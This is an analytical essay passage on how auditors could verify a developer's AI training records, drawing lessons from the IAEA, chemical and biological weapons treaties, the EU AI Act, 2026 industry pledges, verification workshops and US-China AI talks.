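Nuclear inspectors have long had to distinguish losses from theft. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, almost nine times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The plutonium had collected as dust inside the equipment. Confirming this took an expensive physical search, in which the operator cleaned out the equipment and recovered most of the plutonium. An AI agreement should settle beforehand who pays for such a search and whether A must stop training while it lasts.

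A's auditors should compare each explanation A gives with everything A has already declared, because even a true explanation can show that an earlier statement was false. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which blamed contamination on centrifuge parts bought abroad. Tests on Pakistani parts later largely supported this, but it contradicted Iran's earlier claim to have developed its centrifuges without foreign help. The auditors should also expect delay if politicians decide the outcome, since the IAEA's board didn't report Iran to the UN Security Council until 2006.

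Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss what it hides, as they did in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had worked on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them at a site the IAEA regularly visited. The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. Auditors need the same kind of access to find hidden training runs.

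Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can set their instruments to report only chemicals on an agreed list, so a factory doesn't have to reveal its other products. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No state is known to have used this right since the treaty took effect in 1997, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the state that demanded it and might lead the other to demand one in return. Routine random audits would protect B better than a right to demand an audit when it suspects A.

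The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Investigators could not show until after the Soviet Union collapsed that the anthrax had come from a military site. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the treaty, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. Developers could raise both objections to a training audit that replayed few segments and exposed many checkpoints.

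### Laws and pledges so far

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. From August 2026, it lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also punish misleading answers to its requests. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, the figure used in the example above.

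But the Act doesn't require the records that would make detection likely. A developer need not commit to its data before training or keep a transcript that an auditor can replay. The Act's preamble also says that the EU's AI Office should not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance. B gets a more detailed statement from A, backed by a penalty, but must still trust A about most of the contents.

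In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and its reported terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but not verified training records. The same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could watch A publish its commitment and keep their own copy of the hash, but the reported pledges don't require this.

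### The OpenMined demonstration and the AViD workshop

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how an outside test can protect both sides' secrets. According to Harack, the participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. An evaluator could use this approach to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions. It might also let an auditor search A's training data for B's answers, but it wouldn't show that A had supplied all of its data.

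Harack says the approach could be applied at scale today. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from a workshop held a month later, reports that current confidential computing usually can't handle large-scale training, or practical use of the biggest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Harack's claim seems reasonable for smaller commercial models, but replaying a frontier training run would need more than the demonstration has shown.

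The research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety ran a workshop in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Its programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), covered how auditors could detect unreported training and account for computing used in distillation. Participants focused more on proving which model is answering a request. Current methods can probably do this, and developers have a commercial reason to want it because it would also reveal tampering with their own models. The organisers' report lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

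### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. In them, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting incidents, but they don't mention verification.

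The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions, and without a written definition an auditor would have nothing to test.

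Even the incident channel needs institutions that don't yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Cankaya's example rules for a future treaty go much further. One would require developers to lodge a commitment to every checkpoint and its training data with at least one independent body, without revealing the checkpoints or the data. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

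### Is the obstacle political?

Sceptics can point out that better proofs won't help if leaders don't want an agreement. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to think it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those rented abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing objected.

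Researchers who work on verification disagree about how much it would change. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 of them in Berkeley. Some thought that verification that works would remove the main excuse for an arms race, which is that the other side would cheat. Others answered that governments currently think the benefits of racing outweigh the risks, and that being able to check wouldn't by itself change their minds. The participants also found almost nobody in China working on verification for treaties. This is a problem because Beijing is unlikely to trust equipment that only its rivals have designed and tested.

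In reply, Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. New ways of verifying missiles had widened the range of deals the two governments could accept. The example also partly supports the sceptics, since the treaty depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to let American inspectors into Soviet sites.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. If so, two determined governments could start with inspectors and guarded rooms. Better technology would reduce the access each had to grant, and therefore the political will an agreement required. But it can't create that will, and evidence from 2026 suggests that neither government has enough to let the other audit a training run.

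The sceptics' argument is weaker as a reason to wait. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed need years of development, but a serious accident could change leaders' minds in weeks. If A hasn't kept its checkpoints and committed to its data by then, no later treaty can recover the missing evidence.
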